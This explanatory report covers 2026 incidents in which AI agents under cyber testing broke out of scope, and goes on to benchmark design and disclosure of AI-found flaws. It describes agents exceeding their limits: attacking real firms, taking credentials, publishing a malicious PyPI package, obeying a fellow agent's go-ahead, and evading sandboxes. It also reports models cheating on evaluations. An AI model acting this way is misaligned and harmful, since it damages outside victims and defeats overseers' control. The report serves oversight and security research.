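The security-testing company Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models needed only basic techniques to break into the systems they found.

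The most serious breach occurred because a fictional company in the test had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and took credentials, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real in every run but didn't stop.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. The model had recognised early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

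In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic found this encouraging, but cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The model had also already broken into the application before it stopped.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations in tests that Irregular ran. Google also had a case involving Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, the OpenAI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular objected to the term "sandbox escape", which is a fair objection for an environment with an open connection, but the outside organisations were still compromised. When several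 laboratories rely on one contractor, a mistake in its setup can affect all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, chose to allow internet access and carried out 122 runs with a live connection, during which an agent pressured a real software maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing.

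AISI reported the incident on 4 August. According to ComplexDiscovery, it said that the attempts had failed, that it had found no resulting real-world harm and that no model had escaped its sandbox. But because the test had a live connection, isolation did not protect people outside it, and their safety depended on the agent's behaviour.

### From event to disclosure

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion five days after agents first ran commands on its machines. OpenAI made its own disclosure ten days after those first commands, but only one day after linking the intrusion to its agents. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, so about three months passed before anyone outside the company could learn of it. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations within three days and published within six. The two organisations it reached had not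 noticed the incidents.

Both laboratories were therefore fairly quick once they knew, and nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew. Earlier review of the test records would have shortened that delay, but a disclosure deadline would not have, because it runs only from the time someone finds the problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, makes this criticism in a letter, arguing that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic stresses that it found them through a proactive review, which is true, but it began the review two days after OpenAI's announcement.

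This sequence is also the best evidence for disclosing one's own test failures. OpenAI's post led Anthropic to conduct a review, which found that three organisations had been broken into without Anthropic knowing. A private report to Hugging Face would have met OpenAI's obligation to the victim, but it would probably not have prompted that review.

A company that reports its own failure controls the first version of the story. Three days after OpenAI's post, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The full report came out 36 days after the first post and included the most embarrassing material, the warnings missed since May.

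Waiting was reasonable because the investigation was incomplete and some Artifactory users had not yet installed the fix. OpenAI also had two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour and publish their findings separately, which makes its account easier to trust.

Some people suspected that the announcement was an advertisement for OpenAI's models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. That may be fair to the tone, but it casts little doubt on the events, because anyone who thinks the attack was a stunt has to suppose that Hugging Face was in on it, as Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

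### Permission in law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A researcher who attacks a copy on her own machine can authorise the access herself. Testing a live system requires the consent of its operator, who may give it in a contract or in a published policy that invites security researchers to test certain systems within stated limits.

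Researchers sometimes test live systems without explicit consent. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge those who do so in good faith. The policy covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

The policy offers limited protection because it guides federal prosecutors without changing the statute. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws, the system's owner can still sue, and other countries are not bound by it. Calling the work research is also not enough to qualify. The department's example of bad faith was someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owners.

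The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this policy well. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and they did nothing designed to protect Hugging Face. But OpenAI may not need the policy. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and no one at OpenAI appears to have meant to hack Hugging Face. He also said the law on hacking by AI was still unclear.

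Schneier asks why OpenAI faces no charges and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread out of control. The cases probably differ in intent. An American appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI meant its agents to attack computers inside its own test.

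This leaves a gap, because some of the agents recognised the problem. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead when a fellow agent told it to, treating the message as authorisation that only Hugging Face could have given. The statute was written for people, and an agent's reasoning is poor evidence of what its operators intended. It would be better evidence of what they should have known if someone had been reading it at the time.

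### Permission in research ethics

The law and research ethics can permit different things. The standard ethical guidance for this field is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, to work on computers and networks.

The Menlo Report has four principles. Respect for persons includes seeking informed consent and considering people the research affects, even if they are not its targets. Beneficence requires researchers to assess likely harms and benefits and to reduce the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Respect for law and public interest includes openness about methods and accountability for what happens.

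Under these principles, the fourth step of the usual argument is too narrow. People may have a claim to be asked even if the research does them no measurable damage, because it uses their time or deceives them. Researchers can test on a copy of the software, but any maintainers they involve are real people.

In the "hypocrite commits" study, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by submitting small, useful-looking changes. They sent a few flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers under false names. By their account, they revealed the flaws before a maintainer could add a patch to the kernel, so no user was exposed. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

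The maintainers disagreed. They had reviewed the patches in good faith, then discovered that the patches were part of an experiment. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group sent more faulty patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman took them for a continuation of the study and barred the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

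Wu and Lu's one serious point was that maintainers who know about a test will review patches more carefully than usual. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails face the same problem, so they get permission from management without telling the employees. Wu and Lu could have approached the project's leaders in a similar way.

The maintainer in AISI's runs was in a similar position to those in the Minnesota experiment. AISI's conduct is easier to excuse, because AISI had not set out to study maintainers and the agent chose to involve one. For the maintainer, the difference is small, since both experiments took up people's attention without their permission. A finding of no real-world harm does not settle that complaint. Researchers who give an agent live internet access can foresee that it may contact strangers, so they should decide beforehand whom it may contact and how those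 people will find out that they are dealing with a test.

### Were these ordinary mistakes?

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. On this view, someone should have taken the familiar precautions of checking that the environment was offline, monitoring the logs as the tests ran and telling the models which systems they could attack.

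Much of the OpenAI case fits the same description. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, known as chain-of-thought monitoring, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimated that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The 19 July incident inside OpenAI's own network also involved a patch gap, because agents exploited a published Linux kernel flaw that was still present on their host machine.

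Ordinary mistakes don't explain every failure, though. Nobody at OpenAI had left a connection open. The company closed the route it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another almost as soon as testing resumed. A test like ExploitGym measures whether an agent can break through software defences, and a sandbox is a software defence. Developers can therefore rely on the sandbox less as the agent gets better at the test, and they can't patch a flaw that only the agent has found. OpenAI's report concludes that no single control should be relied on and that several independent ones should cover each risk.

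The models' conduct is also harder to dismiss than it seemed in July. According to Axios, AISI said that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. Anthropic, which had described the incidents as mainly operational, later acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". This suggests that the models would still have tended to misbehave if the connection had been fixed, even though they would have lost this opportunity to do so.

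Configuration therefore explains the breaches in Irregular's environments well, but it only partly explains what happened at Hugging Face, where missed warnings and newly discovered flaws also mattered. It is best for researchers to treat their judgment that an agent is isolated as an estimate, which they have to keep checking while the agent runs. A university team testing a weak model may reasonably put the risk of isolation failing close to zero, but a laboratory can't do so when it tests its best model with the safeguards off.

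### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI began stopping its active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and took steps to block the test altogether the next day. It moved the affected workloads into stronger sandboxes and initially cut off all their outgoing connections. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

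Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company restarted them with new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no legitimate solution, to see whether a model stops or looks elsewhere. Anthropic also paused some of its training for several weeks, and OpenAI did the same for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can confirm the pauses more easily than the quality of the new sandboxes.

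In tests reported in September 2026, AISI also simulated the systems that an agent was not supposed to attack, so an agent that went beyond its task could harm nobody. Some agents carried out supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that others would install, although nobody had asked them to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

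The newer model was therefore more than four times as likely to complete one. Greater ability or greater willingness could explain the difference, since failed attempts aren't counted. The rates also apply to models without their usual filters, and OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym suggests that the surrounding software can greatly change such behaviour. Mythos 5 went ahead with a real attack because it had convinced itself that its surroundings were fake. The outsider in AISI's test is simulated, so an agent that correctly reaches the same conclusion may behave worse there than it would on the real internet.

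## Choosing vulnerabilities by their CVE and patch dates

A sandbox can fail, and even when it holds, researchers usually publish something about the test. In either case, the possible harm depends on how many people still run the vulnerable software. Many teams therefore use only flaws that are already public or patched. The CVE and patch dates also affect the results, because a model's training data may include descriptions of older flaws.

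### The rules in use

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the most cautious rule, accepting a flaw only if its maintainers had patched it at least three months earlier. This gives users time to install the patch. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, and its main task is to write an input that triggers a flaw, given a short description of it. For newly found flaws that are still unpatched, the team waits 90 days before publishing them, which gives maintainers time to write a fix.

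CyberGym counts its three months from the date of the patch, regardless of any announcement date. The vulnerabilities it uses come from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which checks every day whether an input that once crashed a program still does. When an input stopped causing a crash, the researchers searched that day's code changes for the one that fixed the vulnerability. This let them date a fix even if the vulnerability never received a CVE record.

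Jang and colleagues have a looser rule for KEX-bench, their set of Linux and Windows kernel flaws. Every flaw is publicly disclosed and patched, but they set no waiting period. Wang and colleagues used a date rule for a different purpose in ExploitGym, restricting its browser flaws to reports filed after 2024 so that V8's own sandbox would be on by default in the versions they tested.

Fang and colleagues wanted one-days and set no minimum age for their 15 flaws. Many of the CVE records they used were only weeks old. All four researchers then worked on a follow-up with Zhu, Kellermann and others. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) included only flaws published after the tested GPT-4 model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The 14 flaws have CVE dates from 1 February to 24 May 2024. The title calls them zero-days because the agents received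 no description of them, but all 14 had public CVE records.

CyberGym's rule therefore excludes flaws for being too new, and the follow-up's rule excludes them for being too old.

### Flaws that are not yet public

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested agents on flaws with no public advisory or fix. Four of the five software environments they built involve flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a variant of a protocol that they constructed. They reported the real flaws privately, and some were still unpatched when tested.

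In most runs, an agent had three hours either to exploit a flaw or to repair it. Some runs included a hint about where in the source code to look. The researchers wrote programs to score the runs, with partial credit and no AI judge. They kept 254 of 288 runs after excluding failures such as crashed infrastructure. For comparison, they tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws.

Heldt and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of disclosure on a model's success, because their collections of public and nonpublic flaws also differ in difficulty, in the systems tested and in how the researchers scored success. On the public flaws, the three systems succeeded in 161 to 201 of the 209 attacks. On the nonpublic ones, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 out of 1, depending on the environment. They add that a flaw with no public solution may still have left traces in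 the training data. The study does not compare the same flaws before and after publication. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model trained after a flaw's publication is usually also more capable.

The study's main finding, that attackers did better in some environments and defenders in others, therefore doesn't depend on timing. On the question of dates, the study shows that such a test can be run without publishing the flaws.

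### What older flaws may do to the results

Public flaws come with advisories, patches and sometimes complete exploits. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, argues that publicly reproduced CVE examples are likely to be in the training data of models that write code. If so, a high score on these examples may partly reflect memorization, and the model may do worse on software it has never seen.

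Studies of whether a model can attack new software should exclude any vulnerability whose details the model might have memorized. There is less reason to exclude these when studying how dangerous the model is to machines with old, unpatched software, because a memorized exploit works as well as a new one.

CyberGym, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, provides the best direct evidence on contamination by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff.

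| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. These results count against a large effect but do not rule out a moderate one, because each figure for the newer flaws depends on 11 successes or fewer. GPT-4.1's success rate was about two-fifths lower on the newer flaws, which could be due to chance or contamination. The comparison also tests only whether models can trigger a flaw. Memory might help a model more in building a full exploit, since published exploits often solve the hardest steps.

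Repeating this comparison on newer models requires adding newer flaws to the set. CyberGym's most recent flaw became public on 21 April 2025. Jang and colleagues list training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.4, so the whole set is potentially contaminated for both models. As a fixed set of flaws ages, it becomes safer to use but less useful for measuring what a model can do with unfamiliar code.

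Jang and colleagues acknowledge that KEX-bench is not free of contamination. Only one of its 40 flaws was published after the cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and only three after the earliest cutoff among the models tested. They don't report separate success rates for newer flaws, which is reasonable because three flaws are too few and most of the runs on them were on Windows, where the agents did worse anyway.

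### A three-month rule applied to the 2024 study

Fang and colleagues' set shows that the two aims can conflict directly. Their paper is dated 11 April 2024, and they give GPT-4's training cutoff as 6 November 2023. The table groups the 14 flaws taken from CVE records by record date.

| CVE date | Flaws | Age when the paper appeared | At least three months old? | After the training cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
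| 27 September 2021 | 1 | 927 days | Yes | No |
| 10 July 2023 | 2 | 276 days | Yes | No |
| 31 January to 22 February 2024 | 7 | 49 to 71 days | No | Yes |
| 12 to 18 March 2024 | 4 | 24 to 30 days | No | Yes |

Eleven of the 14 flaws with CVE numbers were less than three months old when the paper appeared, and the same 11 postdate GPT-4's training cutoff. Excluding flaws less than three months old would therefore have removed every CVE that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. It would have left three flaws in WordPress plugins, two of which share a CVE number, and the oldest flaw, which came from a 2017 academic paper. The agent attacked the flaws some time before the paper appeared, so they were even newer then than the table suggests.

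However, CyberGym counts from the patch date, while these are the dates the CVE records were published. A maintainer may release a fix long before anyone publishes the record, so some of the 11 might have passed CyberGym's actual rule. The most likely candidates are the flaws in Astropy, a Python package for astronomers, and HertzBeat, a monitoring tool. Both have CVE numbers from 2023 but records published in 2024, which suggests that someone knew about them months before publication.

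An early patch wouldn't necessarily have helped, because if the corrected code was public before 6 November 2023, GPT-4 may have trained on it and the flaw would no longer count as unseen. Meeting both aims required a patch released after that cutoff but no later than 11 January 2024, a window of 66 days. None of the 14 CVE dates falls within that window.

For any model, the window is the time since the training cutoff minus the waiting period, so it is wide for an old model and disappears for one tested within three months of its cutoff. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), for example, tested whether AI agents could tell real flaws from false alarms in code from five OSS-Fuzz projects whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent scored 95.5 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Because the task was sorting warnings, the result is only weak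 evidence about exploitation, but it confirms that researchers can find flaws that have been fixed and that the model hasn't seen.

In this case, contamination does not seem to have changed the main result. When given their descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 newer flaws and all four older ones, and both failures had explanations unrelated to memorization.

### Cases the rules handle badly

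A CVE record can appear before the flaw it describes has a patch. CyberGym and KEX-bench would both exclude an unpatched flaw, but a rule based only on the CVE date would admit it, and researchers would want to test on it because it is new. It would be the riskiest kind of public flaw to use, since users would have no patch to install.

The word "patched" can also be ambiguous. Copy Fail was fixed on 1 April 2026, but the fix had not reached any distribution when Theori announced the flaw on 29 April. Under a literal reading of "publicly disclosed and patched", researchers could have used the flaw that day. CyberGym's rule would have made them wait until 1 July, but most users could not install a fix before 30 April, so users would have had two months to install it instead of three. Counting from the day when ordinary users can get the fix would be better, even though that date is harder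 to establish and may differ between distributions.

If a fix has no CVE record, a waiting period counted from the CVE date never starts, and researchers can't use the flaw however old it is. CyberGym avoids this by using the patch date instead. But many organisations rely on CVE records to decide what to update, and they may not notice a fix without one. More systems may therefore still be exposed three months after a silent fix than three months after a well-publicised one. Researchers who want to use such a flaw can request a CVE number first and start the waiting period when the record is published.

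A silent fix may still be public enough to contaminate a test. CyberGym, for example, created its vulnerability descriptions by having GPT-4.1 rephrase developers' commit messages. It excluded flaws whose messages had too little detail; for the rest, the message alone was enough to tell roughly where the flaw was and what caused it. Contamination checks should therefore compare the model's training cutoff with the first public trace of the flaw, which may be a code change from months before the CVE record.

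Some software has a patch that many users never install. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even critical systems can go months or years without an available fix. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, 3 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable. Three months is a reasonable allowance for a browser that updates itself but may be far too short for an industrial controller.

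No fixed waiting period solves this. If researchers waited until every copy was updated, they could never use some flaws. They can choose better by considering what their work would add to what attackers already have. Some of KEX-bench's Linux flaws come from a public collection that includes exploits, so testing on them again gives attackers little help, even if many machines remain unpatched. A first working exploit for a flaw in rarely updated equipment could help attackers a great deal, so researchers have good reason to keep it private whatever the patch date.

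Finally, a patch may not work. When agents tried to trigger CyberGym's old flaws, some of their inputs also crashed the patched versions. The researchers traced 18 such cases, in 15 projects, to incomplete patches, and one flaw was still present in the project's latest release. Its patch date satisfied the three-month rule, but users remained exposed. Researchers can catch many of these cases before publishing by running their successful inputs against the current version of the program.

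### Ways around the conflict

The simplest alternative is to keep old flaws and make the model's memory of them less useful. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues removed names, comments and original file paths from the vulnerable code but kept the flaw. They don't claim the test is free of contamination, because they don't know what was in the model's training data. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw is exploitable in a particular project, uses unpublished answers written by security experts. It also deletes the project's version history, which might contain the fix. ExploitGym's AI judge rejects attacks that merely reproduce a known public exploit.

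These measures make it harder to copy an answer, but the model's training data may still have included what kind of mistake the developers made and how someone exploited it. They are most useful for comparing two agents built on the same model, since both have the same training data.

Researchers can also keep both older and newer flaws and report them separately. *PentestEval* (2025) sorts public flaws by each model's cutoff and places undisclosed ones in the newer group. This takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether scores differ between the two groups, provided that the newer group is large enough, which it is not in KEX-bench.

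Heldt and colleagues tested agents on private flaws and published only totals. This protects users better than publishing the flaws and reduces contamination more than disguising old ones. The researchers released anonymised scores and the scripts that produce their tables. They withheld the code, exploits, patches and records of the agents' actions, and replaced the names of the nonpublic weakness types with group numbers. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but to check whether the environments were fair they need controlled access, which the researchers offer on request.

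The method also suits few teams, because someone must first find real flaws that nobody has published. The sample then reflects what that person knows how to find. Heldt and colleagues chose software from their own areas of expertise and say that their sample is not random. They also used models through hosted services, so material about unpatched flaws passed through the computers of several AI companies. A maintainer who receives a private report may not expect that, and researchers should probably disclose this in the report.

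Researchers could instead run the experiment immediately and delay publication. The agent would attack the flaw while it is too new to be in the training data, and the paper would appear after users have had time to update. Fang and colleagues could have met a three-month rule, counted from the CVE dates, by holding their paper until 18 June 2024. With that delay of about ten weeks, they could have kept all 11 unseen flaws in the study. They could also have published the success rates in April and named the flaws in June.

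Delaying publication means that defenders and policymakers learn later what a model can do, and three months is a long time when new models appear so often. For most academic studies, a delay still seems the best compromise, because it need only cover the details that would help an attacker. But it offers no protection during the experiment. OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset while their test was still running, and delaying publication would not have prevented this. A team testing a very capable model with its safeguards off therefore has a stronger reason to choose flaws that users have already had time to patch, even if the model may remember some of them.

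## Reporting the new flaws that AI agents find

Agents tested only on old, patched flaws can still find new ones. The sandbox contains real code, much of which may remain in the current release, and the agent may not keep to the flaw the researchers chose. In ExploitGym, agents often obtained the secret through a different flaw nearby, and some inputs that agents wrote for CyberGym also crashed the patched versions.

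Other researchers look for new flaws on purpose. They test on the latest version of a program to avoid contamination, so every success is a zero-day that someone has to report.

### The Firefox collaboration

Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, began with a test of Anthropic's own models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, so Anthropic's researchers built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of these CVEs, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of them in training. They then gave it the current version of Firefox, and twenty minutes later it reported a memory flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine.

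One researcher reproduced the flaw in a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues confirmed it. The team then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch, which Claude had written and the team had checked. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic's team while it was working through these crashes. After discussing methods with the team and seeing a few more validated flaws, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to submit all its findings in bulk without checking each one, even if some crashes might not affect security. Anthropic sent 112 reports. The collaboration produced 22 confirmed vulnerabilities. Fourteen were of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148.

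Only about one report in five therefore concerned a vulnerability, yet Mozilla seems to have found the arrangement worthwhile. Its engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches had made the reports trustworthy. Mozilla could run all of these itself. It gave up the finder's judgment about which crashes mattered, but it still received this evidence, and its own staff could judge the crashes better.

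The researchers also asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded with two, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000 in computing. Both exploits worked only on a test version of the browser that lacked some of its defences. Mozilla could act on a proof of concept alone.

### Maintainers with too many reports

curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, had a much worse experience. The project used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, for valid vulnerability reports. In January 2026 it received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). The share of reports that curl confirmed had fallen from over 15 per cent to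 under 5 per cent, according to a Russian-language news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

Some reports were entirely invented. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examined one in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash never happened and the debugging output was made up. Someone still had to read the report and look for the function.

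The false reports have since largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, dates the change to the spring and calls recent reports typically accurate. Better models probably explain most of the change, though ending the bounty may have helped. But the maintainers' workload did not fall. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its security team a rest. In October it received about ten reports a day for several days and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg's weekly report, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

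An accurate report takes longer to handle than an invented one. Stenberg says the team needs hours or days to assess each accurate report, but can usually fix the flaw quickly once it is confirmed. Many reports are duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code. The maintainers cannot ignore them all, because some describe real vulnerabilities and several of the maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

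On 26 October, curl began to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity. Handling them in public lets outsiders help assess and fix them, but it also shows attackers a flaw before users have the fix. This is sensible for minor flaws if the severity rating is right. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still poor at judging severity, and that people are too.

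A human check by the finder would have prevented most of curl's trouble in January but little of its trouble in October, because checking removes false reports but true ones still have to wait for the same few maintainers. Mozilla could invite bulk submissions because they came from one finder whose work it had already examined, and it had staff to sort the results. curl gets reports from many strangers who don't coordinate.

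Smaller projects sometimes want unchecked findings too. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes maintainers of PHP projects who offered to validate the findings themselves, so the engineer running the effort could focus on producing inputs that reproduced each problem. The maintainers decided what each problem meant and when to disclose it. As at Mozilla, they had agreed to this beforehand and received something they could run.

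### What a finder owes the maintainer

The first obligation is to reproduce the flaw and have a person check it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review any report an automated system produces. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to human review as a general rule. OpenAI's reports typically include the flaw's likely impact, the affected versions and steps to reproduce it, sometimes with a ready-made container.

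The report also has to be short enough to use. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated text. Stenberg says AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. He thinks a good report opens with a paragraph by a person explaining the problem, followed by the details.

A proposed fix saves the maintainer work only if it is sound. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, agrees in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that people who go public with a flaw should at least use their AI tools to include a possible patch. Stenberg says the reports he sees rarely contain one. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend automated tests to check that a patch removes the flaw and leaves the program's normal functions intact, but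 they still advise maintainers to review the patch as carefully as any other outside contribution.

Anthropic labels reports that originate from AI and states where each candidate patch came from. Such a label was a useful warning when AI reports were mostly wrong. It helps less now at curl, where all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Maintainers would probably learn more from being told what a person had checked, such as whether anyone had reproduced the crash on the current release.

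Finally, the finder should send reports at a pace the maintainer can sustain. Anthropic's policy is to contact a project before sending a large batch and try to agree on a rate, with an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. The policy covers only Anthropic's own reports, so other people running similar models could still overwhelm a project.

A finder can also take on some of the maintainer's work. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme run with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. OpenAI told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an initial five-day effort found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches merged. Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and assigned its entire security research organisation to the effort, a commitment few finders could match.

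### Anthropic's pipeline in numbers

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. The dashboard figures below are for 2 November 2026, and the definitions are from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the count means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings that one of six security firms examined |
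| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | Real flaws in the firms' judgment, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 | Reports sent to maintainers by this route |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports sent without the firms' independent check, possibly including false positives |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Reports to maintainers of 680 projects by either route |
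| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix, as far as Anthropic knows |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. This rate doesn't apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or highly severe. It also doesn't apply to the direct reports, which make up 63 per cent of the total. Anthropic (2026) calls all 5,087 reported findings "vulnerabilities", but acknowledges that some of the direct ones may be false. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, as Mozilla did, but the published totals don't count these separately.

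Claude's severity rating exactly matched the outside firm's for 88.0 per cent of 1,868 findings. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56 per cent) of its 302 critical ratings, and rated most of the other findings in that group high. A maintainer who receives a "critical" report directly therefore has good reason to reassess its severity before dropping other work.

Anthropic says human review is the "rate limiting step", and the firms have examined only 17 per cent of the candidates. Reporting also lags, as the firms have confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic has reported by that route. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity.

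The third queue matters most to users. Maintainers have patched only 12 per cent of the reported findings. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported findings and 97 patched, or 6 per cent. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of findings reported and not patched has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. That number would probably grow faster if Anthropic hired more reviewers.

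The 12 per cent shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because some reports are recent, some findings are false, and maintainers may reasonably decide that others aren't worth fixing. In an AFP interview published in Khaleej Times as *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel said attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of vulnerabilities. He also said many AI-found flaws are either not real or in software that is never exposed to the internet. These are reasons to report the most dangerous findings first and not to report many of the others.

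The totals can also go down. Anthropic lowered three of them in November after discovering that many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of those duplicates.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

A company that claims to have found thousands of flaws can't safely publish them as proof until users have fixes. Anthropic instead keeps a public ledger of hashes. A hash function converts a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. There is no practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that gives the same string.

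The ledger uses a standard function called SHA-3-512, in the following steps:

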